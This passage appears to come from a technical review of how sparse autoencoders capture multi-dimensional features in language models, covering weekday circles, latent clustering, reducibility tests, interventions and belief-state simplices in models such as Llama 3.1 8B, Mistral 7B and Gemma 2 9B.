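| Active on one input | The whole group | One latent, or a few | A small overlapping subset |
| Latents in the group | About as many as the feature has dimensions | Many more | Many more, often about ten times as many |
| Couplings | Positive | Negative | Mixed |
| ρ | τ or more | −τ or less | Between −τ and τ |

The boundary between tiling and dilution depends on τ. Gurnee and colleagues found ten character-count latents. If neighbours in the sequence have positive couplings because their ranges overlap, and all other pairs have negative ones, then 9 of the 45 pairs are positive and ρ = −0.6. This counts as tiling if τ is 0.5 and as dilution if τ is 0.7.

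The Ising model has two limits as a test for shared features. First, it can account only for causes that some latent represents. If a topic makes two latents co-fire and no latent represents that topic, their coupling will still be positive. Second, zero coupling corresponds to independence only if every firing pattern is possible, but a TopK SAE allows only patterns with k active latents. Competition for those k slots can add negative couplings between unrelated latents. A BatchTopK SAE largely avoids this problem.

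### A benchmark with known features

Nobody knows the true features in a language model, so Bhalla and colleagues first built synthetic data with known features. They made 48 features, six variants each of eight types of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They rescaled the features to the same average size and placed each in a randomly chosen subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each test input was the sum of one point from each of four features, plus a little noise.

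The number of latents needed to capture a shape depends on the dimension of the subspace it occupies, not on how many coordinates locate a point on it. A circle needs only one angle to locate a point but occupies two dimensions. A torus needs two angles and, in this benchmark, occupies four dimensions.

They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million such inputs, allowing between 3 and 25 active latents. To score capture for each feature, they chose decoder directions greedily, at each step adding the one that explained the most remaining variance in the feature's true contribution. They then kept the SAE's actual activations for the chosen latents, set all others to zero, and measured how much of the feature's variance the result reconstructed. Capture is compact if the score is near 1 with only as many latents as the feature has dimensions. A group whose directions span the right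 subspace will still score badly if the SAE uses other latents to reconstruct the feature.

Capture peaked at around four active latents per input. With fewer, the SAEs moved towards tiling, and with many more they moved towards dilution. Even at the peak, the SAEs cannot have captured every feature in full. Each input contains four features, which average between two and three dimensions each and so have about ten in total, but four active latents can span only four dimensions.

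The couplings were clearest at a higher budget of roughly 8 to 16 active latents, where they formed one clean block per feature. This range is close to the number of latents that full capture would need, which is about ten. At lower budgets, the blocks were weak because features shared latents, much like the mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found when too few latents could be active. At still higher budgets, the blocks broke into pieces as extra latents divided up the same feature. Bhalla and colleagues report that even when the SAE had not captured the shapes, they could often recover them by grouping latents after training.

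The benchmark tests whether capture occurs in a setting where the theorem does not guarantee it. The closest pair among 512 random directions in 128 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.38, which is already too high for the guarantee to hold for a two-dimensional feature. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a similar synthetic mixture, a TopK SAE recovered only about 53% of a feature's variance, while a method given the true subspaces recovered 99%.

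### What happens in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs on the residual stream at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens. They compared L1, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, below which the latent stays off, and Matryoshka arranges the latents in nested groups. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and most targeted 64, 128 or 256 active latents per token. The main tests used only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in held-out activations, so poor overall reconstruction is unlikely to explain the results.

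For features, they chose concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, age, colour, dates, days of the week, geographical position, formality, sentence length and political bias. They wrote or collected text for each concept. The temperature set, for example, has 150 versions of "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside" with different numbers. They recorded the activation at the last token and added latents greedily, as in the benchmark.

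On average across the features and architectures, the variance explained levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions. If the SAEs had captured these features, it would have levelled off once the two numbers matched. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs dilute features.

Some overshoot would occur even without dilution. Because activations cannot be negative, a feature centred on the origin needs at least one more latent than it has dimensions, and Dalili and Mahdavi's synthetic SAEs used about two per dimension. The Llama result supports dilution because the curve kept rising far past the feature's dimension. The firing patterns also support it, since each latent was active over a limited range of a feature, rose and fell smoothly, and overlapped with other latents. The reconstruction filled in the feature patch by patch as Bhalla and colleagues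 added latents. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, gives the example of the temperature feature, where a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the range and one labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" fires at the other.

Some of the extra latents may explain variation in subject matter rather than reflect dilution, though, because the formality and sentence-length sets consist of ordinary sentences, whose activations also vary with their subject. The average also hides differences between features. A feature close to a straight line, such as temperature, should be easier to capture than a curve through three dimensions, such as the one for years.

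The evidence also comes from only one layer of one model, and Bhalla and colleagues picked concepts they expected to vary continuously. Such features are the most likely to need several latents, so the results do not show what share of a model's features an SAE dilutes. Capture might also be better at other layers or with other training settings. The synthetic results suggest that capture depends heavily on the number of active latents, and the right number for Llama is unknown because nobody knows how many features are present on each token.

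A comparison between SAEs also supports looking at latents in groups. Bhalla and colleagues matched the latents of different SAEs and found that their decoder directions agreed only weakly, as did their activations on random text. The agreement was strong when they compared only inputs from a single feature. The SAEs had divided each feature among different latents, but each SAE's latents together described much the same geometry.

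### What a small cluster leaves out

If a feature is diluted, a cluster of two or three latents may show only part of it. For example, if 12 latents spaced 30 degrees apart cover a circle and each fires over a 60-degree arc, about two are active at every point. Three neighbouring latents span the whole plane but fire over only 120 degrees, a third of the circle. A researcher who collected the inputs on which this cluster fires would find only that arc, which would be a little over two days if the circle represented the week, and might mistake it for a separate, small feature.

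Here the cluster would still span the plane without the missing latents, but it would leave out most of the values. In a feature with more dimensions, it could leave out some of the dimensions as well. Three latents span at most three of the six dimensions that Gurnee and colleagues needed for the character count. Bhalla and colleagues obtained continuous pictures of the days and colours from three latents each, but they chose those latents using labelled examples. A researcher who starts from co-firing alone has no labels to help judge whether the cluster is complete.

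Cosines between decoder directions are a poor way to find the missing latents, which may point in quite different directions from the rest. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and the conditional probability of co-firing separated the three features most cleanly, while decoder cosines and correlations between activation strengths did not separate them. The test was small, and the much simpler conditional probability did about as well as the Ising model.

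To search without labels, they fitted the Ising model to the firing patterns of a BatchTopK SAE and used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the latents into communities. The algorithm used the absolute values of the couplings, so it could group latents that exclude each other as readily as latents that fire together. They then checked whether each community's activations were concentrated in a few dimensions. This check matters most for diluted features, whose mixed couplings do not form clear communities.

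The search recovered communities for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found one that nobody had looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. This last example is the more useful evidence, because a method that found only features its designers had already studied would add little.

Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless regard grouping latents after training as "a workaround, not a solution". Some latents respond to more than one feature, which blurs the couplings, and no grouping can be better than the latents it starts from. Goodfire likewise does not consider grouping after training the most efficient approach and plans to develop new architectures instead.

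In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tried grouping the latents of vision-model SAEs by correlations and Ising-style couplings, "but without great success". They then built a synthetic benchmark of 128 features, half straight lines and half curved, and measured how much of each feature's variance they could recover from an SAE, which gives an idea of how much grouping helps.

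| Method | Features occur independently | Features tend to occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Best single latent | 36% | 36% |
| Groups from ValuePCA | 60% | 41% |
| Groups from partial correlations | 65% | 59% |

ValuePCA and partial correlations both group latents by their firing statistics. When the features occurred independently, both methods recovered far more than the best single latent. When features tended to occur together, ValuePCA lost most of this advantage, while partial correlations lost much less. Jerpelea and Ananthram suggest that co-firing can lead such methods to merge separate features when those features tend to occur together. Partial correlations, like Ising couplings, measure the link between two latents after accounting for the others, which helps to separate latents that share a feature from latents whose features merely appear in the same inputs.

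## Recovering a cluster's subspace and testing whether it can be split

After finding a group of linked latents, a researcher has to see what the data look like inside the group's span and decide whether the group represents one multi-dimensional feature or several simpler ones that tend to occur together. Engels and colleagues introduced a procedure for both steps in 2024 and used it to find the circle of weekdays.

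### Rebuilding activations from one group

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a group S of latents.
2. Run the SAE on a large sample of activation vectors and discard every vector on which no latent in S fires.
3. For each remaining vector x, set all latents outside S to zero and decode. This gives the restricted reconstruction r(x) = Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, summing over the latents in S.
4. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which these points vary most, and plot the points along the first few.

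Few tokens in ordinary text relate to weekdays, and step 2 selects those tokens without labels. Step 3 then removes whatever else they represent, as long as other latents encode it. This leaves a cloud of points in the group's cone.

Engels and colleagues first tried the procedure on ten-dimensional synthetic data in which each point lay on a circle in one of two perpendicular planes. They trained an SAE with 64 latents on this data. Nearly every latent that ever fired lay in one plane or the other, and a standard clustering algorithm separated the two sets. The restricted reconstructions reproduced both circles. This was an easy case because each input contained only one circle and they told the algorithm to look for two clusters.

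### Choosing the group

In step 1, which is the hard part, Engels and colleagues group latents whose decoder directions have a high cosine similarity. They expect the sparsity penalty to spread many latents over a multi-dimensional feature, so that neighbouring latents point in similar directions. A second toy experiment is consistent with this. An SAE with only two latents for a circle learned an offset b that let both latents fire at every point. With ten latents, the offset shrank to about zero, the directions spread out around the circle, and only some of the latents fired on each input.

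For Mistral 7B, they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, removed every link below 0.5, and treated each set of latents that remained connected, directly or through other latents, as a cluster. The number of neighbours hardly affected whether the weekday cluster appeared. The cut-off mattered more. A low cut-off merged all the latents into one cluster and a high one left each latent on its own, but the weekday cluster appeared over a fairly wide range in between.

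Bhalla and colleagues argue that decoder directions are the wrong evidence because even latents that capture the same feature may have almost perpendicular decoder directions. In their test of five measures, described earlier, Ising couplings and the conditional probability of co-firing separated the known features, but decoder cosines did not. They draw no conclusion about pointwise mutual information, another of the five, which compares the co-firing rate with the rate expected by chance.

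These results seem to conflict, because a search by decoder cosine did find the weekdays in Mistral 7B and GPT-2. Part of the explanation may be that a chain of similar latents can connect two that are not similar to each other. In the earlier example of 12 latents spaced 30 degrees apart around a circle, neighbours have a cosine of 0.87, so the links between neighbours join all 12 into one cluster. But three of those latents spaced 120 degrees apart have cosines of −0.5 with each other, and would look unrelated if examined alone. Bhalla and colleagues examined three latents per feature, in a different model and different SAEs. Their test shows that a low cosine is poor evidence against membership, but it doesn't show that a search by cosine must fail.

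Cosines are also easier to obtain, since they require only the decoder, while co-firing statistics require a large sample of text and are noisy for rare latents. Engels and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by linking two latents if either their cosine or their Jaccard similarity is high. The Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both latents fire, divided by the number on which at least one does.

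### Reading the span instead of the activations

Bhalla and colleagues chose the three latents that best explained the days of the week in labelled examples, and another three for colours, then plotted each feature in four ways.

| What they plotted | Uses the full activation vector | Uses the latents' activations | Uses the decoder directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation vectors (the reference) | yes | no | no |
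| Their projection onto the three latents' span | yes | no | yes |
| The restricted reconstruction | no | yes | yes |
| The three activations as coordinates | no | yes | no |

The projection looked most like the reference. If D is the matrix whose columns are the three decoder directions, the projection of an activation vector x is

D(DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀx

which is the point of the span closest to x. The encoder plays no part in it.

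The circle of 12 latents shows why this helps. Suppose a researcher has found only the latents at 0, 30 and 60 degrees. For an input at 180 degrees, all three are off, so the restricted reconstruction is zero and step 2 discards the input. The projection correctly places the input at 180 degrees, because the three directions span the whole plane.

Using the activations as coordinates adds distortion, because the plot draws the latents' directions at right angles whatever the real angle between them. In the earlier example with directions 53 degrees apart, activations of 3 and 1 correspond to an angle of 13 degrees, but the plot would show 18 degrees because it stretches the 53 degrees between the directions to 90. Shrinkage, absorption and competition for active slots also change the activations. They don't change the span once training has fixed the decoder, although training may have tilted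 the span.

The projection also picks up any other feature with a component in the span. A three-dimensional span in the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B typically captures only about 3% of the length of an unrelated vector in a random direction. The effect can be larger in practice, because features are not randomly placed and many are active at once. Bhalla and colleagues also used prompts in which almost nothing varied except the feature, such as a sentence giving a time and a day, so other features had little effect on how the projections varied. On ordinary text, the restricted reconstruction has the advantage of filtering out other features.

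Their comparison is also only visual, with no score for how well each plot matches the reference, and it covers two features in one model. The argument for the span rests more on the geometry than on these plots. A sensible compromise is to search with restricted reconstructions and then project the activations onto the span found, as Engels and colleagues did before intervening on the weekdays.

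### When a feature is reducible

A plot can show that the points of a cluster fill a plane, but two unrelated one-dimensional features would fill a plane too. Engels and colleagues therefore define when a feature f is reducible. Choose new axes by a rotation R and a shift c, and split the new coordinates into two sets, a and b:

Rf + c = (a, b)

The feature is reducible if, for some choice of axes, the distribution of its values takes at least one of two forms.

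In the first, the feature is separable:

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

The two parts are statistically independent, so knowing one gives no information about the other. An example is the latitude and longitude of places, which always occur together but are better described as two features than as one.

In the second, the feature is a mixture:

p(a, b) = w p(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p(a, b), with 0 < w < 1

The symbol δ(b) means that b is exactly zero, so only a varies on a share w of the inputs, and the rest lie elsewhere. The paper's example is a dog's breed, if the model gives each breed its own direction and only one breed is present at a time.

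Real data rarely fit either form exactly. Even latitude and longitude are not quite independent, because land is unevenly distributed. Engels and colleagues therefore replace the two conditions with two scores. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one part reveals about the other, and the minimum is over all rotations. A value near zero means that the feature nearly separates. In a plane, they try 1,000 angles and estimate the mutual information at each by counting points in a 40-by-40 grid.

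The mixture index is the largest share of points that a narrow band can hold:

M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

Here v sets the direction of the band and c its position, and the maximum is over both. The width is relative to the typical size of v·f + c, and ε is 0.1 in their tests. A high value suggests a mixture, because many points then lie close to one line. Some simple cases give an idea of the scale:

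| Points in the plane | Share in the best band | Separability index |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly around a circle | 22% | high |
| Seven equally common points around a circle | 29% | high |
| Spread evenly over a square | 11% | zero |
| Two equally common one-dimensional features that never occur together | 50% or more | above zero |

The mixture index is not enough by itself. The square has the lowest index of the four, but it is reducible because its two sides vary independently.

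The second row shows a problem with the strict definition. If each weekday were a single point, a line could pass through one day and miss the other six, and the week would count as a mixture with w = 1/7. The index is more sensible here, since 29% is not far above the figure for a full circle. Points between the days would lower the index, which is a reason to look for them.

Both scores are purely statistical, so a feature may be irreducible in the data even if later layers process its axes separately. Engels and colleagues considered a definition based on the model's output when the parts pass through the later layers separately, but it requires choosing a task and a set of prompts, so it cannot be used for an open-ended search.

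### The search in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

In GPT-2 small, Engels and colleagues divided about 25,000 latents at layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly half of the clusters by eye. Three contained circles, with days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century in the correct order. In Mistral 7B, they searched an SAE with 65,536 latents at layer 8 and obtained about 2,700 clusters of 2 to 1,000 latents. They inspected about 2,000 of these and found the days and months again, but no other clearly irreducible feature. The Mistral circles also included "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

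The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component represented intensity, and the circle grew wider along it, so the points lay roughly on the surface of a cone. The weekday cluster therefore has at least three meaningful dimensions, two for the day and one for how strongly the token represents a day. This fits Olah's reading of linearity, in which a vector's direction gives the content and its length gives the intensity.

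They then checked whether they would have found the circles from the two indices alone. For every GPT-2 cluster, they computed both indices in the planes of neighbouring principal components, from the first and second up to the fourth and fifth, and averaged the results. When they ranked the 1,000 clusters by S × (1 − M), the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. They also ranked the clusters by each index separately and scored each cluster by the smaller of its two ranks. This put the days 8th and the years 12th, but the months only 105th.

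The indices are therefore useful for shortlisting clusters, but a high score does not show that a cluster is a feature. Engels and colleagues were unsure whether the other high-scoring clusters were features they had failed to interpret, and whether most multi-dimensional features need more than two dimensions. The averaging is probably a weakness, because uninteresting neighbouring planes lower the score of a cluster with a clear circle in one plane. A feature that is irreducible only in three or more dimensions could also score badly in every plane.

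It is unclear whether the subspace for years can be split. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found that most SAEs had some latents for the last digit of the year, which fire every ten years, and others for the decade. Over a long run of years, the last digit and the decade vary independently. If the model represented the two in perpendicular subspaces, the years would be separable by definition, even though they look orderly in a plot. The GPT-2 circle may be different, but it is worth testing directly for this split.

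### Intervening on the circles

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They used every combination of number and starting day or month, which gave 49 weekday prompts and 144 month prompts.

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
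| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has a circle for the days of the week and another for the months, but it did about as well as random guessing on calculations with either. A circle in a model's activations therefore does not prove that the model can calculate with it.

For the two larger models, they reduced the activation vector on the day or month token to its first five principal components and trained a linear probe to map these onto a unit circle, with the days or months equally spaced. Then they moved the circular part to the position of another day, say from Monday to Thursday, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. If the plane encodes the day, the model should now count from Thursday.

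In the early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a Thursday prompt. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components. The pattern held for both models and both tasks, most clearly for weekdays. The effect disappeared after about layer 17, by which point the model had copied the day to the final token.

In a separate experiment, the researchers projected Mistral's activations on the weekday prompts onto the plane found from the SAE cluster, where the activations formed a circle, and fitted the probe there. They measured success by subtracting the logit (the model's raw score for a token) of the new answer from that of the original answer, so a negative number means that the model scored the new answer higher.

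| Source of the plane | Intervention at layer 8 | Intervention at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on layer 8 activations | −2.58 | 0.03 |
| SAE cluster at layer 8 | −2.01 | −2.32 |

At layer 8, the ordinary probe did somewhat better than the SAE plane, though the plane's −2.01 still makes the new answer about 7.5 times as probable as the old one. At layer 6, the same probe had no effect, while the SAE plane still worked. The probe may well have fitted details of the 49 prompts. Engels and colleagues take the result as a hint that the SAE plane is closer to the model's real feature, but it comes from one feature in one model.

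The experiments show that two dimensions are sufficient to represent the day of the week, which is informative because seven unrelated directions would need more than two. They do not show that the plane is necessary, because the researchers averaged away everything outside it, including any other representation of the day. The SAE version also involved some supervision, since the researchers chose the plane by eye and the probe needed labels to learn which angle corresponded to which day.

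Engels and colleagues also placed the activation at layer 5 of Mistral on a grid of positions around the circle's centre, with radii from 0 to 2, and the model's answer depended mainly on the angle. At layer 30, they compared phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early version lay towards Sunday and the late version towards Tuesday, as expected of a continuous feature under Olah's test.

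In later interventions on Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues moved activations step by step between the average positions of neighbouring values, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the corresponding words changed smoothly, and similar steps worked for temperature, age, years and colours. This result also supports continuous features in the model, but it does not test any cluster's span because the steps followed principal components of the activations.

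Dalili and Mahdavi intervened on Mistral 7B using blocks, which are groups of directions that their autoencoder switches on and off together. Their prompts named a weekday or month and then repeated the sentence up to that word.

| Total probability of | Before removing the block's subspace | After | Before adding the block's steering vector | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any weekday name | 90.0% | 45.2% | 5.0% | 80.1% |
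| Any month name | 86.1% | 40.9% | 5.6% | 78.7% |

Removing the subspaces of other blocks changed the probabilities by less than two percentage points, and adding control vectors never raised them above 12%. The effects are large and fairly specific, but they concern whether the model outputs a weekday at all, which could depend on the intensity direction alone. The earlier experiments instead changed which weekday the model represented.

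### Counting latents is not counting dimensions

The number of latents in a cluster does not reliably give the dimension of the feature they represent. The simplest counterexample is an antipodal pair, two latents whose decoder directions are exactly opposite and so span only one line. An SAE needs such a pair to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, because latent activations cannot be negative. In the synthetic experiment by Dalili and Mahdavi, one-dimensional features took 2.0 latents each, as expected if each was represented by an antipodal pair.

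Most grouping methods also miss antipodal pairs. Firing both latents at once adds nothing, since activations of 3 and 1 produce the same result as 2 and 0. Their cosine is −1, so a search for similar directions places them as far apart as possible, and the researcher mistakes one feature for two. Comparing absolute cosines or looking for strong negative couplings would group them together.

Features with more dimensions also tend to take extra latents, for the same reason. In the clusters of more than three latents that Dalili and Mahdavi measured, the median ratio of latents to main dimensions was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral, so a typical GPT-2 cluster of 24 latents has about 11 main dimensions. The 80% cut-off inflates these ratios, so they are better evidence against estimating dimension by counting latents than for heavy redundancy.

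Single features can be much further from the median. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents in the Mistral SAE for their response to the names of months, although the circle of months needs only two dimensions, or three with intensity. The 12 latents that contribute most to the representation of months account for only 28% of the total activation of the 77 on those names. A small cluster of month latents could therefore span the plane of the circle but carry only a small part of the signal.

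PCA gives a better estimate of the dimension, but the estimate depends on the variance cut-off and the input. A cut-off of 80% can leave out a weak dimension that the model uses. PCA on decoder directions weights all latents equally, even those that almost never fire, while PCA on the restricted reconstructions weights each latent by its use.

### Whether a larger dictionary splits the cluster

The mixture and separability indices test whether a fixed cluster contains simpler parts. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, suggest also checking whether a larger SAE finds those parts by itself. They assume that a model's representations are sparse, non-negative sums of one-dimensional "atomic" features. They prove that if every combination of K atoms occurs with sufficiently varied strengths, no other equally economical dictionary describes the same representations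 exactly. Any smaller dictionary would need at least 2K active latents on some inputs. Under these conditions, the data determine a single correct set of axes for a cluster's span.

They also prove that SAEs of increasing size recover more of the atoms, starting with the most common, if the number of active latents is about right. A small SAE may instead learn "molecules", latents that mix several atoms. Two molecules that share an atom point in similar directions and can look like a cluster with a common subspace. As the SAE grows, the molecules should separate into atoms and the similarity should fade.

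Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. The result most relevant to clusters involves latents that detect words beginning with "a" or with particular two-letter prefixes such as "ab" and "ap". The median cosine between pairs of these latents fell from 0.144 in the SAE with about 32,000 latents to 0.008 in the largest SAE.

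So these latents did lose their shared direction. But the larger SAE also had 128 active latents per input instead of 64, which may explain some of the change. In a related experiment, the latent for the parent feature "starts with a" fired on fewer of the right words in medium-sized SAEs and recovered in the largest ones. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest.

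For clusters built from parents and children, this is a better test than the two indices. It works in any number of dimensions and does not depend on choosing the right plane. It also avoids the problem that the data do not determine the child's direction in a hierarchy. If a child feature occurs only with its parent, we can subtract some of the parent's direction from the child's and raise the parent's activation to compensate, without changing the reconstruction. Peng and colleagues point out that both latents still fire on the same inputs.

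The test is less decisive for circles because the theory assumes one-dimensional atoms. The recovery theorem for features without a hierarchy also requires each atom to sometimes occur without each of the others, but the two axes of a circle are almost always both in use. Peng and colleagues argue that one-dimensional features can trace out a curve simply because their activations are correlated, and they show that small sets of latents reproduce the shapes of dates and colours. A ring of weekday latents is therefore compatible with either a single two-dimensional feature or several correlated one-dimensional features.

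The accounts differ in what should happen as the SAE grows. If the week consists of seven atoms, the latent for Monday should reappear in larger SAEs with nearly the same direction. If the week is one continuous feature, the plane should reappear, but the directions within it should change and become more numerous. The matching method compares single directions, so a second method would be needed to compare the spans of whole clusters. Weekdays would be a poor first test because most text names a whole day, which would tie the latents to seven points under either account. Temperature or colour would give a clearer answer because their values fill a range.

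## Clusters that blend alternatives

A point between two latents' directions can represent either an intermediate value or uncertainty between two alternatives. On the weekday circle, a point between Tuesday and Wednesday represents a time around midnight. But if a model is unsure whether a text is about Tuesday or Wednesday, a point halfway between them could represent equal confidence in each. Some researchers think that language models store probability distributions this way. In 2026, a researcher searched Google's Gemma 2 9B for clusters of latents that do so.

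### How a triangle holds probabilities

Ray, Riechers and Shai, in *the geometry of nonergodic composition*, give the example of a text that opens with "Do not make", which could come from many kinds of source. Suppose there are only three possibilities, and a model puts the probability of a forum post at 50%, an instruction manual at 30% and a recipe at 20%. If each possibility is a corner of a triangle, the model can represent this belief as a weighted average of the corners. With corners at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), for example, the belief is the point

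0.5 × (0, 0) + 0.3 × (4, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 4) = (1.2, 0.8)

The weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are the point's barycentric coordinates, which are never negative and add up to one. At a corner the model assigns all the probability to one possibility, on an edge it assigns none to one of the three, and at the centre it assigns all three the same probability. With two possibilities the shape is a line segment, and with four it is a tetrahedron. These shapes are called simplices, and a simplex with K corners has K − 1 dimensions.

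This arrangement is convenient for predicting text. Suppose the next word is "contact" with probability 2% in a forum post, 30% in a manual and 0% in a recipe. The overall probability is

0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.10

which is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so a later layer can compute it linearly. If the next word does turn out to be "contact", Bayes' rule raises the probability of a manual to 0.09/0.10, or 90%, and the point moves most of the way to that corner.

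The simplest way for an SAE to represent the triangle is with one latent per corner. Dividing activations of 5, 3 and 2 by their total gives the coordinates 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Doubling all three activations leaves the coordinates unchanged, so the triangle is a slice through the cluster's cone. But the coordinates are only as accurate as the activations. With perpendicular decoder directions and λ = 1, the L1 penalty would shrink the activations to 4.5, 2.5 and 1.5, and the coordinates would become 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18. An SAE could instead tile the triangle with latents that each cover a small region.

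If the model were always certain, every point would lie at a corner of the triangle. Engels and colleagues would count such a cluster as reducible because its alternatives never occur together. Whether a cluster holds blends therefore depends on the points inside the triangle.

Dividing by the total can also discard information. Ray and colleagues consider text from several sources, each with its own hidden states. They predict one simplex per source, scaled by that source's probability, so the length of each source's contribution is also informative. As evidence accumulates, one simplex should grow and the others shrink towards zero. They trained a transformer on a mixture of two artificial sources, and a linear map from its activations recovered the predicted shapes with an R² of about 0.985, compared with 0.45 for an untrained network. If language models work the same way, latents for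 rival sources should co-fire more often near the start of a text than later, so a co-firing count would depend on which positions the researcher samples.

### Belief states in small transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, first found such simplices in transformers. They trained small models on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and produce a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens cannot know the current state but can calculate a probability for each one. Shai and colleagues call this distribution the belief state. Let b be the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and let T be a matrix whose entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state i to state j while producing the token just observed. The new belief is

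b′ = bT / (sum of the entries of bT)

Their main process, called Mess3, has three states and three tokens. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 90%. The resulting state produces its own token 85% of the time and each of the others 7.5% of the time. A few short sequences lead to these beliefs:

| Tokens seen | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 33% | 33% | 33% |
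| A | 85% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| A, A | 97% | 1% | 1% |
| A, B | 36% | 59% | 5% |

After an A and then a B, the observer is uncertain which of two states the process is in, because the process may have changed state or one of the tokens may have been unusual.

Over longer sequences, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with 64-dimensional activation vectors on this process, then used linear regression to look for a plane in which the vectors matched the correct beliefs, and found the fractal in that plane. It appeared gradually during training and was still visible on inputs they left out of the regression. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every input to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not just a product of searching 64 dimensions for a known shape.

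In Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief exactly, so a transformer that stored only those probabilities would show the same fractal. Shai and colleagues therefore tried a second process with five states, in which different beliefs can give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token probabilities (R² of 0.31). But Shai and colleagues found this geometry only when they combined the activations of all layers, which is a problem for a search with SAEs because an SAE usually reads a single layer.

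The regressions also need the correct beliefs as labels, which nobody has for ordinary text. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) points out that Shai and colleagues did not intervene on the directions they recovered to test whether the transformer uses them.

Ordinary text presumably depends on many hidden variables at once. To study this, in *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent processes in parallel and combined their outputs into a single token. Representing every combination of states would take 242 dimensions, while representing the five processes separately takes only 10. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance, and the five processes lay in almost perpendicular planes. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to two interacting agents and finds a separate belief geometry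 for each.

These results are encouraging for the study of clusters because, if language models also give each hidden variable its own small subspace, a few latents might span that subspace. In their 2026 paper, Shai and colleagues say that finding such subspaces without labels will take new tools.

### The search in Gemma 2 9B

The Gemma search is an attempt at such a tool. The researcher used a published SAE for layer 20 of the model. It has 16,384 latents, about 68 of which are active on a typical token.

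They first grouped the latents with k-subspace clustering. This method assigns each decoder direction to the nearest of a fixed number of subspaces, refits each subspace to the directions assigned to it, and repeats. It uses only the decoder, so the latents in a group need not co-fire.

They then fitted a simplex to each group with AANet, a small neural network. Its encoder turns each data point into barycentric coordinates, and its decoder is trained to rebuild the point from them, so training moves the corners to places where mixtures of them reproduce the data well. They chose the number of corners beyond which adding another improved the fit only slightly.

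Before turning to Gemma, the researcher tried the method on a small transformer trained on five parallel processes, much like those of Shai and colleagues. With the best settings, five of the six clusters each matched a different process, and the sixth was noise. A linear regression from the clusters predicted the correct beliefs with an average R² of 0.61, ranging from 0.31 to 0.89. This is a success for a method that receives no labels. But the researcher picked those settings out of many in a case where the answers were known, and no such answers exist to guide the choice for Gemma.

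In Gemma, the search produced 13 candidate clusters with at least three corners each, ranging in size from 4 to 26 latents. The researcher selected them by geometry alone, before testing what they predict, and added three "null" clusters for comparison.

### The prediction test

A set of latents can span a triangle even if the position inside the triangle means nothing. To check for this, the researcher used linear regressions to predict the log-probabilities of 50 next tokens per cluster, either from the cluster's barycentric coordinates or from the activation of its best single latent. A cluster passed if the coordinates gave a higher R² across the tokens by a statistically significant margin. The researcher ran the test separately on points near the corners and points in the interior.

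Five of the 13 candidates passed at least one version, and two passed both. According to the study's text, none of the null clusters passed either.

| Cluster (the study's label) | Latents | Passes near corners | Passes in interior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | yes | yes |
| 512_229 | 22 | yes | yes |
| 512_504 | 22 | no | yes |
| 512_471 | 10 | no | yes |
| 768_596 | 6 | yes | no |

Some of the differences are small. Near the corners, the average R² for the 26-latent cluster was 0.61 with the coordinates and 0.54 with the best latent. For 512_229, the figures were 0.38 and 0.24.

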